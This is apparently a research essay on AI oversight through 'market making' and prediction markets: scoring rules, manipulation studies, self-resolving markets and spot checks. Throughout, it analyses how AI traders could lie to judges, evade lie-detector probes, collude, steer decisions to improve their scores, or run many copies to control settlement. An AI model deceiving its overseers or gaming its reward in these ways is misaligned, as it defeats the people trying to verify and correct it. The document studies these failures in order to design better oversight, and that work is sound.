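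Results are mixed on whether probes stay reliable after training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score affects the reward, as long as training doesn't adjust the model directly through the probe. But Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade a detector that influenced only the labels on their training data. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to defeat their method of reading its knowledge, and recommends combining that method with other checks.

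Cundy and Gleave advise keeping a second detector out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. In market making, developers could run such a detector on a sample of stored snapshots. If it found many lies that the exposer had missed, they would have reason to suspect that M had learned from a misled judge, and could retrain M without those arguments.

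## Does making traders pay to move the price deter them?

In a prediction market, unlike in Hubinger's scheme, a trader has to risk money to move the price. That risk could make lying unprofitable even if nobody can question the trader or inspect its internal activity.

### What it costs to move a price

The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) charges traders for moving the price. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, builds it from an ordinary scoring rule for one forecaster. Anybody may replace the current forecast with a new one. Whoever does so will receive the score of the new forecast, but has to pay the score of the old one. Moving the price from p to r therefore earns

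b ln(r/p) if the claim is true, or b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

The second figure is negative for a trader who raises the price of a false claim. The operator chooses b, the "liquidity parameter", and doubling it doubles every gain and loss.

Traders usually deal in "yes" and "no" shares instead of forecasts, and each share pays $1 if it is right. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give the formulas. If traders hold q₁ yes shares and q₂ no shares, the cost function is

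C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and the price of a yes share is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. Each purchase raises the price, so a large order costs more per share than a small one.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has bought any shares, so the price is 0.5. To raise it to 0.9, a trader has to buy about 219.7 yes shares for $160.94. If the claim is true, the shares pay $219.72 and the trader makes $58.78. If it is false, the trader loses the whole $160.94. Someone who believes the claim has a 0.5 chance of being true should expect to lose about $51. Other movements from 0.5 would cost:

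| New price | Cost of the shares | Profit if true | Expected loss at a belief of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $10.54 | $9.53 | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | $51.08 | $33.65 | $8.72 |
| 0.9 | $160.94 | $58.78 | $51.08 |
| 0.99 | $391.20 | $68.31 | $161.45 |

A big distortion is expensive, but a small one costs almost nothing on average.

Each trader pays off the previous forecast, so the intermediate payments cancel and the operator's loss depends only on the opening and final prices. In a two-way market that opens at 0.5, the operator can lose at most b ln 2, or $69.31 in this example. If b were raised from 100 to 1,000, moving the price to 0.9 would cost about $1,609, but the operator's maximum loss would also rise to about $693.

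The same cancellation removes the reward for planting an error and correcting it later. A trader who moves the price from 0.5 to 0.9 and back again breaks even. If another trader moves it back, that trader gets the expected $51.

Traders can still profit from bluffing if others follow. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, point out that honesty is the best strategy in a market of this type when each trader acts once, but not always when traders can trade again. Suppose a trader knows that a claim is false and could earn $58.78 by lowering the price from 0.5 to 0.1. The trader could instead raise the price to 0.7. If somebody takes this as evidence and raises the price to 0.9, the bluffer can then lower it to 0.1, losing $51.08 on the bluff and gaining $219.72 on the reversal. If nobody reacts, the bluffer can still lower the price to 0.1 and earn the original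 $58.78. The bluff loses money only if someone else corrects the price first.

### Can manipulators make a market more accurate?

A manipulator's losses are profits for the people who bet against it. In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that manipulators can therefore improve a market. In their model, a manipulator wants the price close to a secret target. The other traders know the average target and allow for it, so the average has no effect on the price. But the more the target can vary, the more an informed trader can win by betting against the manipulator. This gives traders a reason to find out more, which can make the price more accurate on average.

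A particular purchase may still push the price the wrong way. In the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains that the theory compares markets before anyone knows what a manipulator wants. The possibility of manipulation attracts better-informed traders, even though each manipulative trade on its own moves the price.

The argument works only if there are informed traders who can afford to bet against the manipulator. Hanson and Oprea's model has no budget limits or trading costs. Its traders don't mind risk, and they all know how strongly the manipulator wants to reach its target.

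Huang and Shoham note that the result does not apply to market scoring rules such as the LMSR. The example with b = 100 suggests a reason. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge has a 0.5 chance of being safe and can pay for an inspection that would settle the matter. At a price of 0.5, knowing the answer would earn the engineer $69.31. If a manipulator has pushed the price to 0.9, knowing the answer would earn $120.40 on average. But the engineer could earn $51.08 of this without an inspection, by moving the price back to 0.5. The inspection still adds only $69.31, so the manipulation gives the engineer no extra reason to pay for it.

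In early laboratory experiments, markets withstood manipulation. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes a 2006 experiment in which some traders earned a bonus for high prices. The other traders knew about this bias and allowed for it. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues) added observers who could not trade and had to forecast an asset's value from its price. Some traders earned a bonus if the observers made a particular forecast. These traders tried to distort the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

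In both experiments, the manipulators also bore the losses from their trades. Deck and colleagues removed that cost. Eight traders each received a hint, correct two times in three, about whether an asset was worth 100 or nothing. Forecasters watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes. In 16 of the 20 rounds, a manipulator who knew the true value joined the market. The manipulator had plenty of cash and was paid only according to how much the forecasters put on the wrong outcome.

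These manipulators destroyed the information in the market's prices and misled the forecasters. Some information survived in the unaccepted offers to buy and sell. Deck and colleagues designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and ran only one session with them. The experiment shows that a well-funded manipulator can defeat a market, but not how often one would.

### Small shocks in 817 markets

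*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the largest field test. It used Manifold, a website where people bet with play money that they could convert into charitable donations. In each of 817 markets, the researchers randomly chose to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5, or leave it alone. They moved the price with a single bet, and excluded any market where that bet would have cost more than the equivalent of $2.

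Immediately after the bets, the raised prices were about 10 points higher, on average, than the lowered ones. If other traders had undone the shocks completely, this gap would have closed. It shrank slowly instead:

| Time since the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the shock gone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The last figure includes 46 markets that had already settled. In the others, 41 percent of the shock had disappeared after 60 days. By contrast, Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment at racetracks in which the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes.

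In their model, an error might last for two reasons. Traders have limited money and dislike risk, so they stop betting before they have fully corrected the price. They may also treat the new price as evidence and change their own beliefs. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 1, a shock from 0.5 to 0.55 faded by about 40 percent before the price settled, leaving most of the error in place. When the simulated traders adopted the market's price as their belief, the shock did not fade at all.

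Small errors are also barely worth correcting. In the LMSR example, a trader who knows that the right price is 0.5 can expect to make about $51 by correcting a price of 0.9, but only 50 cents by correcting a price of 0.55. Manifold uses a different formula, but the profit still shrinks much faster than the error. A manipulator who distorts the price only slightly risks little and gives other traders little reason to correct it.

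Some kinds of market resisted better. The share of the shock that had gone after a week was:

| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the 24 hours before the shock | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

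Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5 percent level, and these features may not have caused the difference. Still, the pattern fits the model, since an outside estimate gives traders something to rely on besides the manipulated price. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37 percent of the shock had disappeared after a week.

The effect persisted with real money. In a follow-up, the researchers moved prices by 4 points in 110 markets where people could exchange their winnings for dollars, at an average cost of $15.72 per bet. The gap between the two groups shrank but was still visible on each of the six days with complete data. Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have understated the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the bet size. A very large shock might not last as well, since other traders would find it less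 credible.

### Ten copies of one model

Corrections depend on some trader knowing better, which is a problem if all the traders are copies of the same language model. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Several of them also ran the earlier experiment in which a cooperative trader argued with M.

Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traded through an LMSR with b set to 100. Each started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next over 50 questions, with three rounds of trading per question. The questions came from TruthfulQA and offered one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers compared these markets with a form of debate without a separate judge, in which each copy answered the question, read the others' answers and reasons, and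 answered again. In both setups, the adversaries' task was to oppose the truth.

| Honest copies | Adversaries | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

(The paper also gives 67.6 percent as the score for a market with no adversaries, while its appendices give 68.0 and 70.4 percent for that case.)

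A single copy answering alone scored 70.2 percent, more than any of these markets. The market held up better than debate when most copies were adversaries, although the difference is clear only with nine adversaries. One likely reason is that a trader who keeps losing has less money to bet on the next question, whereas a debater who was wrong can argue just as much on the next one.

The adversaries were also inconsistent. The researchers calculated how strongly the copies' errors were correlated across questions. The correlation between two honest copies was 0.70, so adversaries that reliably gave the opposite answer would have had a correlation of −0.70 with the honest copies. The actual correlation was −0.33. More capable adversaries might have done more damage.

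The correlation of 0.70 between honest copies also explains why the market didn't improve on a single model. If each copy is wrong on 30 percent of questions and their errors are independent, then one copy's mistake says nothing about the others, and each of them still has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. With a correlation of 0.70, that chance rises to 79 percent. Begin and colleagues convert the correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

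N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, this gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4. Adding copies cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. In the experiments, accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 percent as the market grew from five to 40 copies.

Much of the correlation appears to come from preference optimization, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answer that people prefer. In Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation between copies rose after this training from 0.56 to 0.80 for the version with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the one with 70 billion. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 67.9 to 78.1 percent. So training can make each trader more accurate while leaving the market with fewer independent opinions.

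Mixing models helped somewhat. Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which would make ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Shared errors weaken Hanson and Oprea's argument for markets of this kind. If a manipulator backs a misconception that every honest copy holds, none of them knows to bet against it, and they may even bet on it themselves.

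### Did the adversaries deter themselves?

Begin and colleagues also report that the cost of trading can make adversaries trade less. In a market with two honest copies and eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 percent when the adversaries skipped any turn when the price of the true answer was above 0.65. With nine adversaries, it rose from 58.4 to 75.2 percent. They call this "self-deterrence" and describe the adversaries as voluntarily declining about 45 percent of their trades.

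The experimenters' software made this choice for the adversaries, cancelling the bet if the price of the true answer was above the threshold. The adversaries received the same instruction as before. It included the current prices but not their balances, their past losses or any aim of making a profit, so they had little basis for deciding that a bet was too expensive.

The software also set the size of each bet by multiplying the trader's wealth by the gap between the trader's stated confidence and the price of its chosen answer. An adversary therefore spent more the lower the price of its answer. Suppose the true answer is priced at 0.8, and an adversary with $100 is 95 percent confident in the false one. It would spend $75, which is enough to raise the price of the false answer from 0.2 to 0.62.

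The experimenters' rule also helped the market by using the price of the true answer. It cancelled adversarial bets when the market was already right, and allowed them when it was undecided or wrong. A real adversary doesn't have the answer key and can act only on what it believes. If the market was wrong because the copies shared a misconception, an adversary might mistake the misconception for the truth, bet against it, and so push the price towards the right answer. This may be how a market with eight adversaries scored higher than the 70.2 percent of one honest copy.

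Much of the improvement seems to have come from keeping the adversaries out. At another threshold, 0.40, the software cancelled 87 percent of their bets, because a market that opens at 0.5 is already above it. Accuracy with nine adversaries was again 75.2 percent.

Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the traders followed a fixed rule and that adversaries with better strategies might overcome some of the protection. They also treat the result as an upper bound because the models were overconfident and placed very large bets. The experiment shows that a market does better if somebody removes adversarial bets at the right moments, but not that the risk of losing money would lead an adversary to remove them.

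### When a trader can afford to lose

A stake deters a lie only if it exceeds what the liar would gain outside the market. In the LMSR example, a contractor who would earn $10,000 from having a bridge declared safe could raise the price to 0.9 for $160.94, a small fraction of that gain. The operator could raise the cost to about $16,094 by setting b to 10,000, but would then risk losing up to $6,931 on this one question.

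Huang and Shoham motivate their model with a researcher who is up for tenure and wants a market to predict many citations for their paper. They assume that the manipulator cares only about the final price. If it trades last, it simply pushes the price as high as it can. If an honest trader follows it, the result depends on what that trader suspects:

- An honest trader who knows about the manipulator ignores its trade.
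- If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator does best by imitating someone with the strongest possible evidence.
- If the honest trader is unsure, the manipulator may have to vary its story, because the strongest evidence can be so rare that always claiming to have it would arouse suspicion.

One proposal is to limit how far the price can move on each turn. An honest trader stops when the price reaches what they believe, while the manipulator keeps pushing, so the manipulator is usually the last to finish. In simulations with an unsuspected manipulator, the price when the honest traders finished could be much closer to the truth than the final price. The operator could therefore stop the market at that point. But if there is no manipulator, this rule would cut off the honest trader with the most extreme evidence.

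Wealth also matters when a trader is sincere. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) observe that prices lean towards the beliefs of the traders with the most money, who may not know the most. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with one rich, biased trader, who shifted the price in proportion to their share of the market's money. The distortion was temporary, but lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the market price. These findings support limiting how much one trader can bet, where an operator can enforce the limit.

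For an AI in training, the stake can be part of the reward rather than money. A developer can then set the penalty for lying as high as they like, provided they can tell which claims were false. But the penalty restrains a trained model only as far as training has changed its behavior. An AI that cared more about getting a dangerous plan approved than about its score could accept the loss, as the contractor would.

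### When a trader can move the settlement

Even a trader who cares only about profit will lie if the lie changes what the market settles on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence of this from Polymarket, a large prediction market. One of its contracts paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. After the contract launched, large Bitcoin orders began arriving outside Polymarket in the last ten seconds of each period, and the price movement partly reversed soon afterwards.

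Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In normal periods, a side that the market gave a 90 to 100 percent chance just before the end lost only 1 percent of the time. In manipulated periods, such a side lost 34 percent of the time if the late orders went against it. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators based on their profits, without directly observing anyone's intentions. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months and roughly broke even in the others.

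In August 2026, Polymarket started using Bitcoin's average price to settle the contract, and soon it was averaging over the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 suspected accounts made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In an equally long period afterwards, the same accounts made $8,000.

Traders can also control the settlement together. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade on a result and then decide it by voting. If the second person is likely enough to trade, the first sets the price at 0.8 or 0.2, whichever side suits them better. If the first chooses 0.8, the second raises the price to 1 and both vote yes. With b at 100, the first earns $47 and the second $22. The price predicts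 the vote perfectly, but both traders may have private information that points to no. A panel of AI judges that could bet on its own verdict would have the same opportunity.

Hubinger's trader has this power by design, because the market settles on the opinion of the judge the trader is trying to persuade. Suppose traders had to buy shares that paid out according to the judge's final probability. A trader with a false but convincing argument could raise the price from 0.5 to 0.9 for $160.94. If the argument permanently persuaded the judge to give the claim a probability of 0.9, the shares would pay $197.75, for a profit of $36.81. Averaging the judge's opinion over time, as Polymarket averaged the price of Bitcoin, would help only if the judge soon changed their mind. A trader who knew that the claim was false and moved the price back to 0.5 would lose the same $36.81. Unless there is a better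 way to settle a market without an observable outcome, making traders pay to move the price penalizes those who correct the false claim.

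## What settles the price when nobody can verify the answer?

Suppose the full evidence gives a claim a probability of 0.2, but a trader raises the price from 0.2 to 0.8 with a lie that the judge never stops believing. Suppose also that the trader earns the improvement in the price's log score, as in Hanson's market scoring rule. Whether the lie pays then depends on what the operator scores the price against:

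| Settlement | Trader's average reward |
|---|---|
| The observed outcome (true two times in ten) | −0.83 |
| The judge's final opinion (0.8) | +0.83 |
| A later forecast (0.5, for example) | 0 |

Every defence of the market maker depends on how the market settles. Refuting a lie, or catching the trader that told it, removes the trader's profit only if the judge's final opinion changes. A liar loses money on its stake only if the market settles against the lie.

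### Observed outcomes

An observed outcome is the best basis for settling the price when there is one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes that pay people for answers nobody can check, and advises against using them when the truth is available. When the outcome is known, a proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever anybody else reports, while under those schemes a participant's best report depends on what the others do.

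Even when an outcome can be observed, someone has to report it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that a market is only as reliable as its process for deciding what happened, and presents language models as natural candidates for making that decision. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, describes the methods now in use. Questions about data recorded on the blockchain can settle automatically. Others go to a named arbiter, a network of reporters or a vote. In a vote, those who backed the final result earn a reward, while the rest earn nothing and may lose part of their stake. This pays voters for agreeing with one another, so the market settles according to their opinion.

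Many questions have no outcome to look up. Lehmann's examples include side effects that only a patient can feel, and the results of a policy that a government decided against. Sometimes the outcome can be observed, but it makes the payment worthless. An expert whom a firm will pay next quarter has an incentive to say that the firm won't go bankrupt, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem, and so might an AI's forecast of whether a plan is dangerous.

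The market that Hossain and colleagues propose avoids the wait by settling on evidence from the traders, who can then influence the settlement by choosing what to submit.

### Falsehoods that survive every rebuttal

Hubinger's scheme settles the price using the judge's final opinion. Hubinger conceded that this opinion might rest on a falsehood that survives every counterargument, even if M's training works perfectly. He thought market making would probably do better than debate here, though he wasn't very confident. The main attraction for him was getting a similar result from a myopic trader.

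The refutation argument doesn't cover a falsehood of this kind. The trader has no reason to correct it, because no correction would move the judge. Once M has learned that judges end up believing the falsehood, it posts their mistaken probability before anyone argues for it. The trader then earns nothing more from the falsehood and moves on to other claims, while M continues to post the mistaken probability.

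Nobody knows how common such falsehoods are. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, about one in six people who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one, but they had read only a few short turns. Some might have switched back after reading more.

### The question from 1690

Sometimes the judge would reach a good answer eventually, but not in the time available. The commenter Wei Dai had this problem in mind when asking about judging liberal democracy in 1690. Wei Dai thinks that even after centuries of thought, people are still very confused about parts of democracy, such as whether voting is rational and what stops bad ideas from spreading under free speech. Much of the evidence people now use didn't exist in 1690, so no trader could have presented it.

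A judge who stayed unsure would do less harm, because M would then post a price near the middle. Wei Dai expected most people to find it hard to stay unsure.

Training on easier questions may not prepare M for such a case. Suppose the judge's opinion settles within ten rounds on every training question. One possible M predicts the judge's opinion after ten rounds, and another predicts the opinion the judge would eventually settle on. They give the same answers on every training question, so the training loss can't distinguish them. On the democracy question, the first might give 0.3 and the second 0.9.

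Hubinger guessed that if M did try to report a settled opinion, it would average over many possible stopping points instead of using a fixed cut-off. That average could still give the early rounds a lot of weight.

Wei Dai was thinking of decisions people might have to make quickly, such as whether to support a system of government based on AI, or how to respond to a hostile superintelligence that was extorting their resources. Reaching a stable view on these could take people orders of magnitude longer than on any question in M's training. Hubinger agreed that this was worth taking seriously. M's price doesn't show whether it reflects a first impression or a settled view, so users would get no warning.

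### Settling on a later forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose settling a market on its own last forecast. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each reads all the earlier forecasts and states a probability once.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
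3. The last forecast, r, becomes the settlement. A trader who moved the price from p to q earns r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

The formula measures the improvement in cross-entropy, which measures how badly one probability predicts another. If the last forecast were exactly 1 or 0, the formula would give the same reward as the logarithmic market scoring rule.

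Suppose the previous price is 0.5 and the last forecast is 0.8. A trader who reported 0.7 earns about 0.17. Reporting 0.8 would have earned about 0.19, and reporting 0.95 only 0.05.

But the later traders can see the report and may believe it. If reporting 0.95 moves the last forecast to 0.95 as well, the trader earns about 0.49. Exaggeration raises the reward because a trader earns more when two confident forecasts agree than when two cautious ones do. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a trader's evidence supports 0.49, and the only later trader has hardly any evidence. The first trader raises its reward from almost nothing to about 0.64 by reporting 0.99.

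Hiding the report from the last trader doesn't solve the problem, because the trader who made the report would then shift its forecast towards what somebody without its evidence would say.

### How independent evidence removes the gain

Srinivasan and colleagues' solution is to have enough independent evidence arrive between the report and the last forecast to wash out the exaggeration. Suppose the trader really believes 0.7. Each later trader takes the earlier forecasts at face value and then makes an independent check that is right 80 percent of the time. An honest trader can't predict which way the later checks will move the price, so it expects the last forecast to equal its own belief, and its average reward is 0.08 however many checks follow. The average reward for reporting 0.95 falls with each check:

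| Independent checks, including the last trader's | Average reward for reporting 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 10 | −0.17 |

With five or more checks, this exaggeration earns less than honesty.

The general proof puts a limit on how far a trader can shift its own expectation of the last forecast. For k independent later traders, the shift is at most

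¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k.

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence turning up, whether the claim is true or false, and δ measures how much the evidence tends to differ between the two cases. If η is 0.05, keeping the shift below 0.01 takes 28 later traders when every check is right 80 percent of the time, and 302 when every check is right only 60 percent of the time. These are worst-case figures, but they show how much the scheme depends on later traders knowing something useful.

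Small exaggerations are the hardest to rule out. The more similar the implications of two pieces of evidence, the more traders must come later to stop someone from passing one off as the other, although the gain from doing so is small.

The last k traders get a flat fee because too little evidence comes after them. If k is 5 and the operator wants to score 20 traders on average, it would give the market a 4 percent chance of closing after each forecast. The market would then run for 25 traders on average, and each would have an 18 percent chance of getting the flat fee. If k were 302, scoring 20 traders would take about 322 traders in total. An operator with k trusted traders can put them last and doesn't need to close the market at random. In scalable oversight, the trusted traders would presumably be people, and each would need useful evidence of their own.

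### Do AI traders meet the assumptions?

The proof assumes that the traders are perfectly rational and risk-neutral. It also assumes they have a common prior, meaning that they all start from the same probabilities and know that they do. Finally, their evidence must be independent given the true answer, so that one trader's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

AI traders will find it hard to meet both of the last two conditions. Copies of one model may come close to sharing a prior, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If five copies all misread the evidence in the same way, they amount to one check, and reporting 0.95 still earns 0.42. By the measure Begin and colleagues used, no number of Llama copies could be worth more than about 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models' mistakes are more independent, but there is less reason to expect those models to share a prior.

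In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues accept that people's evidence usually overlaps, and suggest combining the self-resolving market with their rule of ignoring reports without reasons. The process would stop at random, and each expert would earn a reward for moving the judge's belief closer to its final value. The reasons also let later experts correct anything misleading.

Under this rule, a trader risks a loss when it lies. Suppose it invents a failed load test and lowers the judge's probability that a bridge is safe from 0.9 to 0.1. The trader loses about 1.76 if a correction brings the judge back to 0.9, and gains the same amount if the lie survives. A trader should therefore expect to profit from lying only if the lie is more likely than not to survive, whereas Hubinger's trader keeps its 0.8 in both cases. But the market again settles on a judge's opinion, so a trader still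 profits from a falsehood that no correction can dislodge. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest using a language model as the judge, since it wouldn't need to be paid, and leave experiments to future work.

### Traders who all say the same thing

Traders could also collude by all reporting 0.99, whatever their evidence. No trader gains by reporting anything else, because the last forecast will still be 0.99. In a market that opened at 0.5, the first trader earns about 0.64 and the later ones earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues can't eliminate this equilibrium, but they think traders will find it unappealing because its rewards are low, while honest traders can expect to earn something.

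This is less reassuring if the traders are copies of a model that maximizes their total reward. As in an ordinary LMSR market, that total depends only on the opening and final prices. If the price opens at 0.5, a team can earn at most ln 2, or about 0.69, which it gets by agreeing on complete certainty, whether the answer they agree on is yes or no. An honest team would need conclusive evidence to earn as much.

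Traders would also do just as well if they all swapped "yes" and "no", though Srinivasan and colleagues consider it exceedingly unlikely that they would coordinate on this. A worse equilibrium appears if the operator scores each trader against the forecast made a fixed, even number of places later. Traders can then alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 and earn unlimited rewards. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this.

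### Traders who disagree about the basics

Brown and McCormick examined the self-resolving market as a way to decide whether one claim is relevant to another, and concluded that it isn't generally truthful unless traders share a common prior. They imagine two groups of traders, each with its own prior and inclined to dismiss the other as ignorant. If the last trader comes from one group and ignores the other, everyone in the other group is scored against a belief they reject. Those traders would score better by misreporting their beliefs, so the two groups can't ignore each other and stay honest.

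Suppose one group puts the probability at 0.9, the other puts it at 0.2, and the last trader is equally likely to come from either group. If the last trader reports their group's belief, the expected last forecast is 0.55. Every earlier trader then does best by reporting 0.55, even though neither group believes it.

Brown and McCormick suspect that a market whose traders have very different priors may be no better than a vote weighted by money. One remedy they mention is to settle only when the last few prices are close together. They don't know how much disagreement the market can tolerate.

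The paper also warns about markets where traders are anonymous. The proof requires k different traders after each scored one, but an operator who can't identify traders can only count trades. One adversary could make several of the last k trades without supplying any independent evidence. An AI that can run many copies of itself could do this easily.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

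The proofs also assume that forecasts don't affect what they forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. A forecast of 90 percent would trigger the extra care and turn out badly wrong. A forecaster paid only for accuracy does best by predicting exactly 70 percent, so the patients get no extra care and 90 percent of them die.

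Asking for a separate forecast for each option creates a new problem, because the AI can score higher by steering the decision to a worse option whose result is easier to predict. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm that can be applied to a choice between two bridge repairs. Repair A works half the time, and repair B works a quarter of the time. If the AI reports this honestly, the engineer picks A and the AI's expected log score is −0.69. If it says that A works only 20 percent of the time, the engineer picks B, and the AI's honest forecast for B scores −0.56 on average.

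Hudson's remedy is to ask two AIs and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A more predictable result then raises both scores equally, so neither AI gains by steering the engineer. Hudson proves that if both AIs know the true probabilities, the engineer chooses the better repair in every equilibrium. In simple simulated environments, training this way made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and could remove manipulation the models had already learned.

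This helps only if somebody observes how the chosen repair turns out. If a low price leads the engineer to close the bridge, nobody will find out whether it would have failed, so the market still has to settle according to someone's opinion.

### Paying for agreement in practice

The experiments that Lehmann reviewed give mixed support to schemes that score people by comparing their answers. The simplest schemes reward people for giving the same answer, which discourages them from using what only they know. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

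In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them based on how their reports compared with other players'. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. A group that received a flat fee was more truthful. However, the game favoured the flat fee because coordinating was easy and telling the truth took no effort.

The best results came from a 2021 experiment in which Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some were told they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. This group was more accurate than people paid a flat fee and nearly as accurate as people paid on the outcomes. But the superforecasters were themselves scored on the outcomes and took no part in the game, so the participants couldn't collude with them. A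 developer without such a reference group can't count on the same result.

Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend these schemes yet, mainly because participants don't understand how their reports affect their pay. A model in training doesn't need to understand the rules, because training reinforces whatever behavior is rewarded. The incentives could therefore work better on AI systems than on people, but they could also lead copies of a model to collude without planning to.

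*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested language models with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other participants' answers. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, which were used only to measure accuracy. Training on the peer prediction score recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when it was trained to deceive. It worked better with a 135-million-parameter expert model than direct grading did with a 7-billion-parameter judge, which is about 50 times as large.

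This is good evidence that a weak model can help train a stronger one towards the truth. But the method still relies on the truth being what makes the answers predictable. If all the models learned the same misconception from their training data, an answer that repeated it would help predict the other answers just as well.

### Checking a random sample

Developers could also pay to verify a random sample of questions. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule stays proper even if there is only a chance it will be applied, because multiplying every reward by the same constant doesn't change which report earns the most. Researchers could therefore get honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate, as long as they might repeat at least one.

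Spot checks work fully only if the unchecked questions go unscored. Suppose developers verify a tenth of the questions and settle the rest on the judge's opinion, and M can't tell which ones are verified. If a claim deserves a probability of 0.2 but the judge's final probability is 0.8, M minimizes its expected loss by pricing the claim at 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, which repeats most of the judge's mistake. If the developers score M only on the verified tenth, its best price is 0.2, but they lose nine tenths of the training data.

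Deterring the trader requires large penalties. Suppose a lie earns 0.8 from the judge, while the best honest argument earns 0.1. If the developers check one question in 100, the penalty for a lie has to exceed 70. They can set it that high, but the model would receive it so rarely that training might reinforce many lies between penalties.

Developers can also use a sample to audit the judge. If they verify 300 random questions and find none where the judge ended up wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that the judge is wrong on less than 1 percent of questions like these. This is the most direct way to find out how often falsehoods survive every rebuttal, but if each check took an engineer a week, 300 checks would take nearly six years of work.

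Some questions can't go into the sample, however much the developers spend on checking, and M may learn to recognise them. An inspector can repeat a load test, but nobody can check now whether a new design will stay safe for a century. M could learn to predict the truth about load tests but the judge's opinion about the next century. It would then do well on every question the developers checked, but its answers about the next century could still be wrong.
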